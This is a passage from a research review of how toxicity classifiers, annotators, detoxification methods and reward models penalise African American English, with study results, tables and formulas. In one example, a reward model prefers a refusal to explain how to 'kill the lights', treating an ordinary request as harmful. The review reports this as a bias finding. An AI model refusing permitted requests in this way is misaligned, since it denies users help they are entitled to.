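| Founta | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The activists' labels are the most surprising, because the activists were hired to reduce bias. But they labelled tweets from the same keyword search that Waseem and Hovy used, so any bias in the choice of tweets remained.

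These classifiers are old, but newer ones have similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that it scored AAE as 1.8 times as toxic as SAE on average and gave it 8.8 times the score for "identity hate", though a ratio can be that large when both scores are tiny. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, including two current guard models (language models that screen text for harmful content). In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. The study compared languages, so it doesn't measure any penalty for AAE, but it suggests that newer systems still react to how a message looks.

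### Is the AAE in these datasets typical?

A correlation between AAE and toxic labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) found toxic labels on 97% of the AAE tweets in their Davidson test set and 71% of those in their Founta test set. The Davidson figure doesn't represent AAE tweets in general. It is so high mainly because the dataset's makers searched for Hatebase terms, and Davidson and colleagues point out that some of those terms are particularly common among AAE speakers. The reclaimed slur, the n-word spelled with "-a", was 15 times as common in the AAE-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones.

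Such data contain almost no harmless AAE, so a classifier trained on them could learn that AAE predicts toxicity even if every label were correct. Better labellers wouldn't prevent this, but adding ordinary AAE tweets might.

The correlations are also partly circular. The dialect classifier counts words, so a slur that is common in Black neighbourhoods makes a tweet look more like AAE and also makes a toxic label more likely. Sap and colleagues checked this by removing the tweets that contained each word in turn. Removing those with the reclaimed slur cut the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset from 0.141 to 0.047, so the slur accounted for most of it. The larger correlation with "abusive" rose slightly. No single word explains that correlation, though several swear words together could.

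### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested the labelling itself by giving annotators (the people doing the labelling) different information about the same tweets. They used 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and split the annotators into three groups. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw software's estimate of the tweet's dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five people in each group rated each tweet. The table shows how many of the answers about AAE tweets were "yes" instead of "maybe" or "no".

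| What annotators saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when annotators knew either the dialect or the writer's likely race. The average for "offensive to you" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they knew the likely race, but knowing the dialect made no statistically significant difference.

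This is the best evidence that some of the bias comes from the labelling, since the tweets were identical. But besides information about the writer, the instructions told annotators that the reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. The race group's instructions also included example tweets by Black authors already marked as not toxic. Some annotators may have just followed these cues, which would explain why telling them the dialect changed their answers about other people's reactions more than their answers about their own. Sap and colleagues add that some people may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

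The paper reports these results only for AAE tweets, so the longer instructions may also have made people more lenient about all tweets. A better experiment would name the dialect without explaining any words, and include SAE tweets for comparison. This one shows that annotators label AAE differently when they have more context, but not whether they understood the tweets better or were just obeying the instructions.

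### Are the annotators prejudiced?

If prejudice causes the harsh labels, people with more racist beliefs should rate AAE more harshly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in two studies. In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, including five in AAE without swearing. They also answered questions that measured, among other things, resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

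People with stronger racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the harmless AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which explains less than 1% of the variation. They were not significantly more likely to rate the posts as offensive, which is closer to what most toxicity datasets ask. They had a much stronger tendency to miss racism in posts that demeaned Black people, where the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings was −0.574.

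The second study was closer to how researchers usually build a dataset. A smaller group of 173 people rated 571 posts, and some of the 270 AAE posts contained swearing or slurs. Annotators who were conservative or held more traditional values rated the AAE posts as more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and these ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Conservative annotators were especially likely to rate posts with the reclaimed slur as racist.

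Disapproval of swearing could explain part of this. In the first study, people with traditional values also rated swearing as more offensive in posts that weren't in AAE. An annotator who dislikes swearing would label many AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset as offensive, even with no view about the people who wrote them.

White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. But only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. The researchers also grouped people by race, not dialect. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and those who do may disagree about what is acceptable in public. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can't fix the labels just by hiring more Black annotators.

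### Is it the grammar or the words?

Annotators could be labelling AAE tweets as offensive because unfamiliar grammar makes them uneasy, or because they are reacting to swear words and slurs. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tried to separate these explanations. They trained one classifier on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, then used software to replace the swear words and slurs in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

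The Davidson classifier gave a toxic label ("offensive" or "hate speech") to 98.6% of the original tweets and 66.0% of the reworded ones. For the Founta classifier, the share labelled "abusive" or "hateful" fell from 95.7% to 56.5%, and the "hateful" label alone fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, repeated the test and broadly confirmed that swear words matter, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

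The reworded tweets were still more than twice as likely to get a toxic label as AAE tweets in general. Some probably still contained a swear word. Harris and colleagues checked a small sample by hand, and only 78% had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. Others may have been real insults. "Brittany dry butt" isn't much less insulting than the original, and the Davidson classifier classified both versions as offensive.

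Among AAE tweets, grammar seemed to make hardly any difference to how often the Davidson classifier labelled a tweet offensive. The rate was 28.5% for all AAE tweets, 28.3% for those with features such as "finna", 27.9% for those with habitual "be" and similar markers, and 28.7% for those with "ain't" and similar words. Because the comparison included only AAE tweets, it doesn't show how the classifier would label the same messages in SAE. The list of features was also crude because it included "gonna" and "wanna", which people use in most kinds of casual English.

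AAE speakers can use "his ass" to mean "him", so a swear word can be part of the grammar. An annotator who doesn't know this use could take it for an insult. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Google's free toxicity scorer, Perspective, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

The figures from Davidson and colleagues also show how strongly a single word can affect the result. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, the Davidson and Founta classifiers each gave a negative label to more than 99%, whichever group the vocabulary suggested. Once that word was present, the rest of the dialect could hardly raise the total any further. (The groups did differ in which negative label they got. The Davidson classifier was more likely to choose "hate speech" for the white-aligned tweets and "offensive" for the AAE-aligned ones.)

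But this slur and the common sexist insult they also studied are too rare to explain the whole pattern. The Davidson classifier gave a negative label to about 22% of AAE-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for at most a quarter of that gap. Other swear words could explain much of the rest, and so could harmless AAE words that often appear beside them.

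Results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences, suggest that classifiers learn to recognise harmless swearing more easily than harmless reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four models its makers tested handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly recognised only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs. They attribute this to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If they are right, the problem is partly a lack of these particular examples, rather than a general shortage of AAE.

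Grammar does matter for other penalties. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models were most likely to continue AAE in SAE when the text contained negative concord or other features of sentence structure. So a model could have one bias that depends mainly on grammar and another mainly on vocabulary.

### What attempts at repair reveal about the cause

If the bias comes from wrong labels, correcting the labels should work better than adjusting the classifier. The evidence mostly supports this, but the best test is incomplete.

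Xia and colleagues adjusted the classifier with adversarial training. One part of their model turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a second part predicts toxicity from those numbers, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict the dialect from them. The researchers trained the adversary in alternation with the other two parts, which they adjusted to minimise

$$\alpha L_{\text{toxicity}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{dialect}}$$

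Here $L_{\text{toxicity}}$ is the error in predicting the toxicity labels, and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ is lowest when the adversary does no better than chance. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.05, which put most of the emphasis on hiding the dialect.

Hiding the dialect from the classifier had mixed results. With the Founta dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets that it called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. With the Davidson dataset, the share that it called offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The Davidson test set had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the rise is about two tweets, but there was no improvement on a much larger set of AAE tweets either. When almost every AAE tweet in the training data has a toxic label, hiding the dialect also removes much of the information the classifier needs to predict the labels.

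Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) reported more success with a combination of classifiers, which substantially reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. But we can't infer from this how the bias arose, because a classifier can improve when its designers compensate for bias in the data.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared changing the labels with other ways of reducing bias. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets from the Founta dataset in white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to "non-toxic". One relabelled tweet read "Retweet if you f*** with this", where "f*** with" means "like". They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. When three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84%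 on average.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets called toxic | Black authors' tweets called toxic | White authors' tweets called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training that discounts dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Only the third of tweets that were hardest to learn | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing about one in nine of the toxic AAE labels narrowed the gap between Black and white authors by nearly a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. No other method did as well. This supports the idea that wrong labels cause part of the bias, but removing toxic labels from AAE tweets would make a classifier more lenient towards AAE even if the labels had been right. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to remove the same number of toxic labels from AAE tweets at random and show that this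 narrowed the gap less.

The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because it could come from labels that the method failed to correct, from the shortage of harmless AAE in the dataset, or from real differences in what people tweeted. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 in this way outside research and recommend hiring AAE speakers or experts to do the labelling.

### How the labels reach language models

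A biased toxicity classifier affects a language model only if developers use it to build or test the model. They can use it to filter the pretraining corpus, and most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored AAE lower. They can also use it to steer a finished model away from toxic text, which researchers call detoxification.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxifying a language model affects its handling of AAE. They tested four methods on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, all using labelled comments from news sites. The methods included training the model further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation, and keeping only the least toxic of ten continuations, as scored by a classifier.

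The fourth, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model to change the probability of each possible next token $x$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(x) \times P(\text{non-toxic} \mid x)^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets how strongly the second model influences the output. Suppose the second model gives "finna" a 60% chance of being non-toxic and "going" a 90% chance (these numbers are invented). With $\omega = 1$, "finna" loses a third of its probability relative to "going". With $\omega = 10$, it loses 98%. A mild bias in the labels can therefore almost remove a word from the model's output.

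Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on non-toxic AAE tweets was about three times its perplexity on their white-aligned equivalents. The ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers made GeDi stronger. This ratio is a poor guide to practical harm, because perplexity grows enormously when a method suppresses even a few words in a text. At GeDi's default strength, perplexities were nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

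Human ratings give a better idea of how much detoxification harms a model's writing. Xu and colleagues had the original and detoxified models continue the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets, and crowdworkers chose the better continuation. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they did worse on topic, fluency and style after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi, one of the detoxified models, only half as often after AAE prompts. The raters may not have known AAE well, which makes their judgements of fluency and style less reliable than those of topic.

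Xu and colleagues blame the labels, both because annotators misjudge AAE and because many toxic comments target minorities. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Comments on news sites probably contain little AAE, so training on them could also make a model worse at AAE simply because the dialect is scarce in the data. A useful control would be to train the same model on a random mix of toxic and non-toxic comments.

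Developers also use toxicity classifiers to test models, which can hide the damage. If a classifier wrongly treats AAE as toxic, a model that avoids AAE will look safer. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. When the same classifier filters a model's training data and evaluates the model, its mistakes improve the final safety score.

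Perspective's bias is also hard to trace to particular labels. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a popular test of toxic output, describes Perspective's training data as comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. But Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which runs the service, never fully documented who labelled the comments or how. It also retrained the model, sometimes without telling users. When other researchers later rescored the prompts from that test, 49% fewer counted as toxic, so studies from different years may not be comparable.

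Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Developers still use other toxicity classifiers, including guard models based on language models. The largest companies publish little about their filters, so it is unclear how much they rely on such classifiers to filter training data. Even after Perspective shuts down, the old labels could still affect any corpus that developers have already filtered with it, and newer classifiers that learned from its scores.

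Many developers now discourage toxic answers through preference tuning, which relies on a different set of human judgements. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rejected Dialects* that these judgements can introduce their own biases if the people who supply them are unrepresentative.

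## Do reward models score the dialect lower, and why?

Reward models consistently give lower scores to AAE that software has converted from SAE. They score AAE written by people sometimes lower and sometimes higher, so it is still unclear whether they penalise the dialect or just odd spelling. The models are also slightly worse at picking the better of two answers when both are in converted AAE. Prejudice among raters is probably not the main cause, because raters have seen hardly any answers in AAE.

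### How a score could pass a bias on

A reward model starts out as a language model, but the developer changes its output from a prediction of the next word to a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training usually treats the scores of two answers to the same prompt as a prediction of which one the rater chose:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

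If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The scores then steer the main model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this tuning aims for:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \times e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

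Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores count. If a reward model scores the AAE version of an answer one point lower than the SAE version, the probability of the AAE version relative to the SAE version falls by 63% with $\beta = 1$ and by more than 99% with $\beta = 5$. A small but consistent penalty could therefore almost remove AAE from a model's answers.

Both formulas depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model took two points off every answer to a prompt in AAE, the tuned model would come out the same, because the differences between those answers wouldn't change. So a dialect penalty matters for tuning only if it applies to the dialect of the answer.

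Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. Researchers can still score any answer by calculating how much more probable the tuning has made it, so they can test these models for bias in the same way.

### Who supplies the judgements?

According to Mire and colleagues, the raters are typically crowdworkers, and developers disclose little about them. One exception is the PRISM dataset, which includes detailed documentation of its participants' demographics. Four of the 17 popular reward models that Mire and colleagues tested had no public preference data.

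Many open datasets use ratings from a language model instead of a person. GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, and at least six of the 17 reward models were trained partly on that dataset. Some of the six were also trained on human ratings, so one reward model can reflect both human and AI ratings. Other datasets use no ratings, because their makers assume that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. The largest companies don't publish a breakdown of human and AI feedback, so it is unclear how far AI has replaced human raters in commercial models.

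AI raters can be prejudiced too. The *Nature* study found strong covert stereotypes about AAE speakers in GPT-4, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings could learn them.

### What 17 reward models did with AAE

Mire and colleagues chose models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 prompts. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE. It first applied ten grammatical rules from *VALUE*, such as dropping the copula, and then ten rules from PhonATe, a tool that respells words to reflect AAE pronunciation.

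All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version. Their accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% in SAE and fell by 1 to 7 percentage points in AAE, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

The researchers also compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions of each answer. They report the gap as an effect size, which is the average difference divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Every model scored the SAE versions higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03.

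The comparison most relevant to tuning kept the prompt the same and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models gave the SAE answer a higher score, even when the prompt was in AAE. The average effect size was 0.57 after an AAE prompt and 0.62 after an SAE prompt, so the penalty for an AAE answer was almost as large when the prompt was also in AAE.

The results were very different for human-written AAE. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts, most of them the matched tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. Six models scored the SAE versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The table shows results for six of the 17 models, with a positive effect size meaning a penalty for AAE.

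| Reward model | Built from | Change in accuracy on AAE | Effect size, machine-made AAE | Effect size, human-written AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | −2 points | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2B baseline | Gemma 2B | −2 points | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | −5 points | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | −2 points | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| GRM-distill | Llama 3 8B | −4 points | 0.87 | −0.26 |
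| Tulu 2 (UltraFeedback) | Llama 3 8B | −6 points | 0.93 | −0.03 |

### Why do the two sets of texts disagree?

Both sets have serious flaws. The human-written texts are mainly tweets, which aren't responses to a prompt, so the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. Reward models aren't used that way, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how this affects the scores.

Including the DPO models also makes AAE look more favoured than it is. The three models with the strongest preference for human-written AAE were all DPO models. Their scores measure how much tuning changed the probability of a text, which may mean little for a tweet without a prompt. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five scored SAE higher, five scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The average effect size for these 12 was 0.02, which is close to zero.

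The machine-made texts have the right format, but many are barely AAE. The software turned "person" into "pussen", "euthanize" into "ufenize" and "inclusive" into "inclusify". AAE-speaking linguistics students rated PhonATe's versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A formal answer about identity theft would probably sound even less natural. A reward model may give "pussen" a low score because it looks like a spelling mistake, and a developer would want spelling mistakes to score low.

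The dialect classifier's results also suggest that something other than AAE lowered the scores. The software raised the average probability of AAE in the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the probability was 0.19 for the SAE versions and 0.39 for the AAE versions. The texts with the large, consistent penalty were therefore the ones the classifier rated less like AAE. The classifier counts words and does not detect most grammar, but the respelling rules should have produced some of the words it recognises.

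Respelling may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Mire and colleagues list eight cases in which a model chose correctly in SAE and wrongly in AAE. In four of these, the wrong answer was very short and had few or no respelled words. One prompt was to divide 45 by 9. The right answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong answer, "22.5", was unchanged. In another case, a model scored "1234" above a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN. The refusal used "deh" for "the" twice and omitted "is" twice. A penalty on text that looks wrong could produce these errors even in a model that interpreted every word correctly.

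Other cases are harder to explain this way. When asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, one model chose the right answer in SAE, but in AAE it chose a refusal to help with "harmful or illegal activities, such as killing lights". Both AAE answers were long and contained respellings.

Adding the same number of random spelling mistakes to the SAE answers would be a useful control. Scoring versions with only the grammatical changes would also help, since the published results combine grammar and spelling. The best solution would be for AAE speakers to write answers to ordinary prompts, which Mire and colleagues recommend as future work.

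### What if only the question is in AAE?

Yang tested ten newer reward models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found much smaller effects. Each model scored the correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAE version.

Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores depending on the problem's dialect. Five scored the answer higher after the SAE problem, and three scored it higher after the AAE one. On average, scores were higher after SAE for programming problems and higher after AAE for logic and planning, with no clear difference for maths. No task had an average effect larger than 0.25.

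These results don't conflict with those of Mire and colleagues, because the answers never changed dialect. These results show that the dialect of a question can shift a score, but a shift that applies equally to every answer has no effect on tuning. The shift could matter if a developer used the scores to decide which conversations to keep as training data, since a conversation in AAE might fall below the cut-off.

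Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" In nine of the ten models, tokens that appeared only in AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that reward models don't penalise AAE words as such, only some uses of them in context. But the words in the two lists also differ in meaning. "Calculate" is a poor answer to this question in any dialect, so the test is weak evidence of how a reward model would treat two versions of the same answer.

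### Where could a penalty come from?

Raters probably saw too little AAE for their views of the dialect to have much direct influence on the reward models. Mire and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on samples from the public preference data behind 13 of their models. The average probability of AAE was between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's ordinary SAE answers. Averages could hide a few AAE texts, but probably not enough to change that conclusion. Raters could still have an indirect influence if, as seems likely, they prefer polished answers to careless ones. A reward model trained on their choices may then score AAE lower because it doesn't distinguish features of the dialect from carelessness. Mire and colleagues didn't test this by showing raters the same answers in both dialects.

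As Mire and colleagues suggest, the lack of AAE in preference data is a more plausible explanation for the lost accuracy, but it can't explain a penalty by itself. If every comparison is between two SAE answers, the model is never taught how to score an AAE answer. The score it gives one depends on what it learned from those comparisons and what it knew before them. We can't tell from the 13 models whether more AAE would help, because their preference data all contain about equally little of it.

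The reward model may also inherit the penalty from the language model it is built from. Christian and colleagues give the best evidence of this kind of inheritance, though they studied values, not dialect. They compared ten reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using prompts that asked for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before reward-model training.

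Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same, even after some 77,000 comparisons. With another dataset, overcoming most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons. A pair of models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a clear gap, perhaps because the researchers' training method preserves more of the original language model.

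A dialect bias could be harder to remove than these value differences. Ordinary preference data contain many answers about love, freedom and success, which can correct an inherited leaning on those topics, but so little AAE that they would hardly correct a bias against it.

The published results contain a few hints that reward models inherit their treatment of dialect from their base models. RM-Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2B baseline learned from the same public preference data, yet the effect size for machine-made AAE was 1.03 for the Mistral model and 0.58 for the Gemma one. Four models built from Llama 3 8B with different preference data were closer together, at 0.68 to 0.93. Yang's experiment included four models from one series by the developer Skywork. The two built from Qwen scored answers higher after SAE problems (by 0.32 and 0.48 points), and the two built from Llama did not (−0.03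 and −0.22). But these models also differ in size and perhaps in training. On human-written AAE, the four Llama 3 models ranged from a penalty of 0.25 to a preference of 0.26 despite sharing a base model.

For the matched tweets that make up most of the human-written pairs, Yang found that the AAE versions typically had 2.9 times the perplexity of the SAE versions. Only six of the 17 reward models penalised the AAE tweets. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the inheritance explanation, that a reward model gives low scores to any text to which its base model assigns low probability, because nearly all 17 should then have penalised them.

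The most likely explanation for the penalty on machine-made AAE is that reward models learn what normal writing looks like in pretraining, then learn from preference comparisons that careful answers are better. Almost nothing in the preference data teaches them to treat AAE differently from bad spelling. Researchers could test this by training two reward models from the same base model on the same comparisons, but adding human-written AAE versions of some answers, with the original choices, to one model's data. If that model's penalty shrank, too little AAE in the preference data would be at least part of the cause.

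### Do finished models turn AAE into SAE?

Training a chatbot with a reward model that favours SAE answers should make it write SAE even to people who write AAE. The 2026 audit *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found signs of this in six tuned models. The researchers used Google's Gemini to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE. They split each tweet into an opening and a continuation, then asked the models whether the AAE or the SAE continuation followed better.

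| Model | Chose AAE after an SAE opening | Chose AAE after an AAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Phi-4 | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 20.1% | 30.4% |

Four of the six models usually chose SAE even after an AAE opening, but five were more likely to choose AAE when the opening was in AAE.

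The result also depends on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a simpler way of choosing the cut, all six models chose the AAE continuation more than half the time after an AAE opening, and Phi-4's rate rose from 40.1% to 60.1%. The researchers argue that the simpler cuts sometimes leave missing or repeated words where the SAE continuation joins the AAE opening, so the models avoid that continuation for reasons unrelated to dialect. This is plausible, but because the result changes with the cut, the multiple-choice test is weak evidence that models favour SAE.

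The researchers therefore rely more on a log-probability score. Their definition simplifies to the following, averaged over all the tweets:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{SAE cont.} \mid \text{SAE opening}) \times P(\text{SAE cont.} \mid \text{AAE opening})}{P(\text{AAE cont.} \mid \text{SAE opening}) \times P(\text{AAE cont.} \mid \text{AAE opening})}$$

The score was positive for all six models, regardless of how the researchers cut the tweets. But a model that adapted to the opening would also get a positive score if SAE was easier to predict overall. Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and other models predict such text easily, so we would expect a positive score even without any tendency to correct AAE. The perplexities are somewhat better evidence, because the SAE continuation was more predictable for every model even after AAE openings. Gemini's authorship could have contributed to that result too.

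By this measure, the preference for SAE was strongest for tweets with negative concord or other features of clause structure, and weaker for tweets with markers such as habitual "be". But in the *Nature* study, habitual "be" evoked the covert stereotypes most strongly. This suggests that a model's preference for SAE text and its stereotypes about AAE speakers have at least partly different causes. The comparison is rough because tweets with different features also differ in length and topic.

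The researchers used activation steering to shift the models towards AAE without retraining them. This method takes the average difference between a model's internal states for AAE and SAE text and adds it to the model's states as it runs. To choose which layers to steer, they scrambled the AAE features in the input and then restored the model's original state one layer at a time. They steered the four layers where restoring the state did most to bring back the preference for AAE. Steering randomly chosen layers also helped, but less.

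Even with steering, the models chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening only 50% to 66% of the time. Steering changed their scores on general knowledge and maths tests by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which were which. In 73% of their judgements the steered continuation matched the dialect better, and in 10% the unsteered one did. They thought the AAE was exaggerated in 35% of the unsteered continuations and 5% of the steered ones.

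None of this shows that reward models cause the preference for SAE. The audit tested no reward models, and it didn't compare any model before and after preference tuning. Base models already predict AAE worse than SAE, so the preference could come from pretraining. It could also come from SFT on example answers in SAE. The DeepSeek model's developers made it by training a Qwen model on example answers alone, without a reinforcement learning stage, and SAE continuations were still more predictable to it after AAE openings. Steering changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced that behaviour.

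### Do AAE speakers want answers in AAE?

A reward model that favours SAE answers might reflect what users want. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Finding A Voice*. They took 100 ready-made conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. They then used Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's lines with low, medium or high amounts of AAE. Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the conversations.

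The raters gave the SAE chatbot the best ratings on every quality, from warmth to grammar. Its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting its role. The versions with the most AAE did worst, and they also had many more respelled words than the others. The raters said the AAE usually sounded like a young man's, although the researchers had asked for a middle-aged woman.

Reward models most consistently gave lower scores to texts full of respellings, and the AAE speakers in this study disliked those texts too. This makes the penalty on machine-made AAE harder to interpret as prejudice.

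The result was different for speech. Eight AAE-speaking students rated spoken versions of the chatbot, and they preferred an African American voice reading SAE text to all other combinations, including a standard American voice reading the same text. They also found the chatbot warmer and more like themselves when it used a small amount of AAE than in the standard version. These students apparently didn't object to a chatbot that sounded African American, but they didn't want it to use a lot of AAE.

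Finch and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were a small group from one university who judged only other people's conversations. The study also can't show whether a chatbot should reply to AAE in AAE, because the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's lines. They left the user's lines from the original dataset unchanged and gave the user a standard American voice in the spoken version. A chatbot that uses AAE with someone who doesn't could easily seem inappropriate, even to people who would welcome AAE in reply to their own.

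A larger study suggests that preferences depend on the setting. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 judge AAE written by language models. People wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. They tended to prefer SAE as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. When the models were given suitable prompts and examples, their AAE seemed as authentic to the judges as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. The poor ratings in the chatbot study may therefore partly reflect how those models were prompted.

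SAE may therefore be a reasonable default for a chatbot that gives medical advice. That doesn't justify a reward model that is less accurate on AAE, or one that lowers the score of an AAE answer when the user has asked for one. A tool that continues or edits someone's writing also differs from a chatbot with its own voice, because turning "ain't nobody" into "nobody" changes how the writer sounds. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Developers could test whether their reward models' scores reflect these differences by scoring AAE and SAE answers to prompts that ask for AAE, ask for SAE, or leave the choice open.

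## Does tuning on human feedback remove, hide or add to the bias?

Tuning on human feedback mostly hides the bias. In the best-known comparison, overt stereotypes became much more favourable after tuning, while covert stereotypes hardly changed. There is no good evidence that tuning makes covert stereotypes worse, though it hasn't been ruled out. The comprehension gap, however, may widen after pretraining. A study of other varieties of English found that it did, mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

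### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 without tuning on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which had that tuning. They measured stereotype strength and favourability. Favourability is the average rating of the five adjectives that a model links most strongly to a group, using survey ratings from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Statistically significant change? |
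|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, overt | −0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Favourability, covert | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |
| Stereotype strength, overt | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, covert | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |

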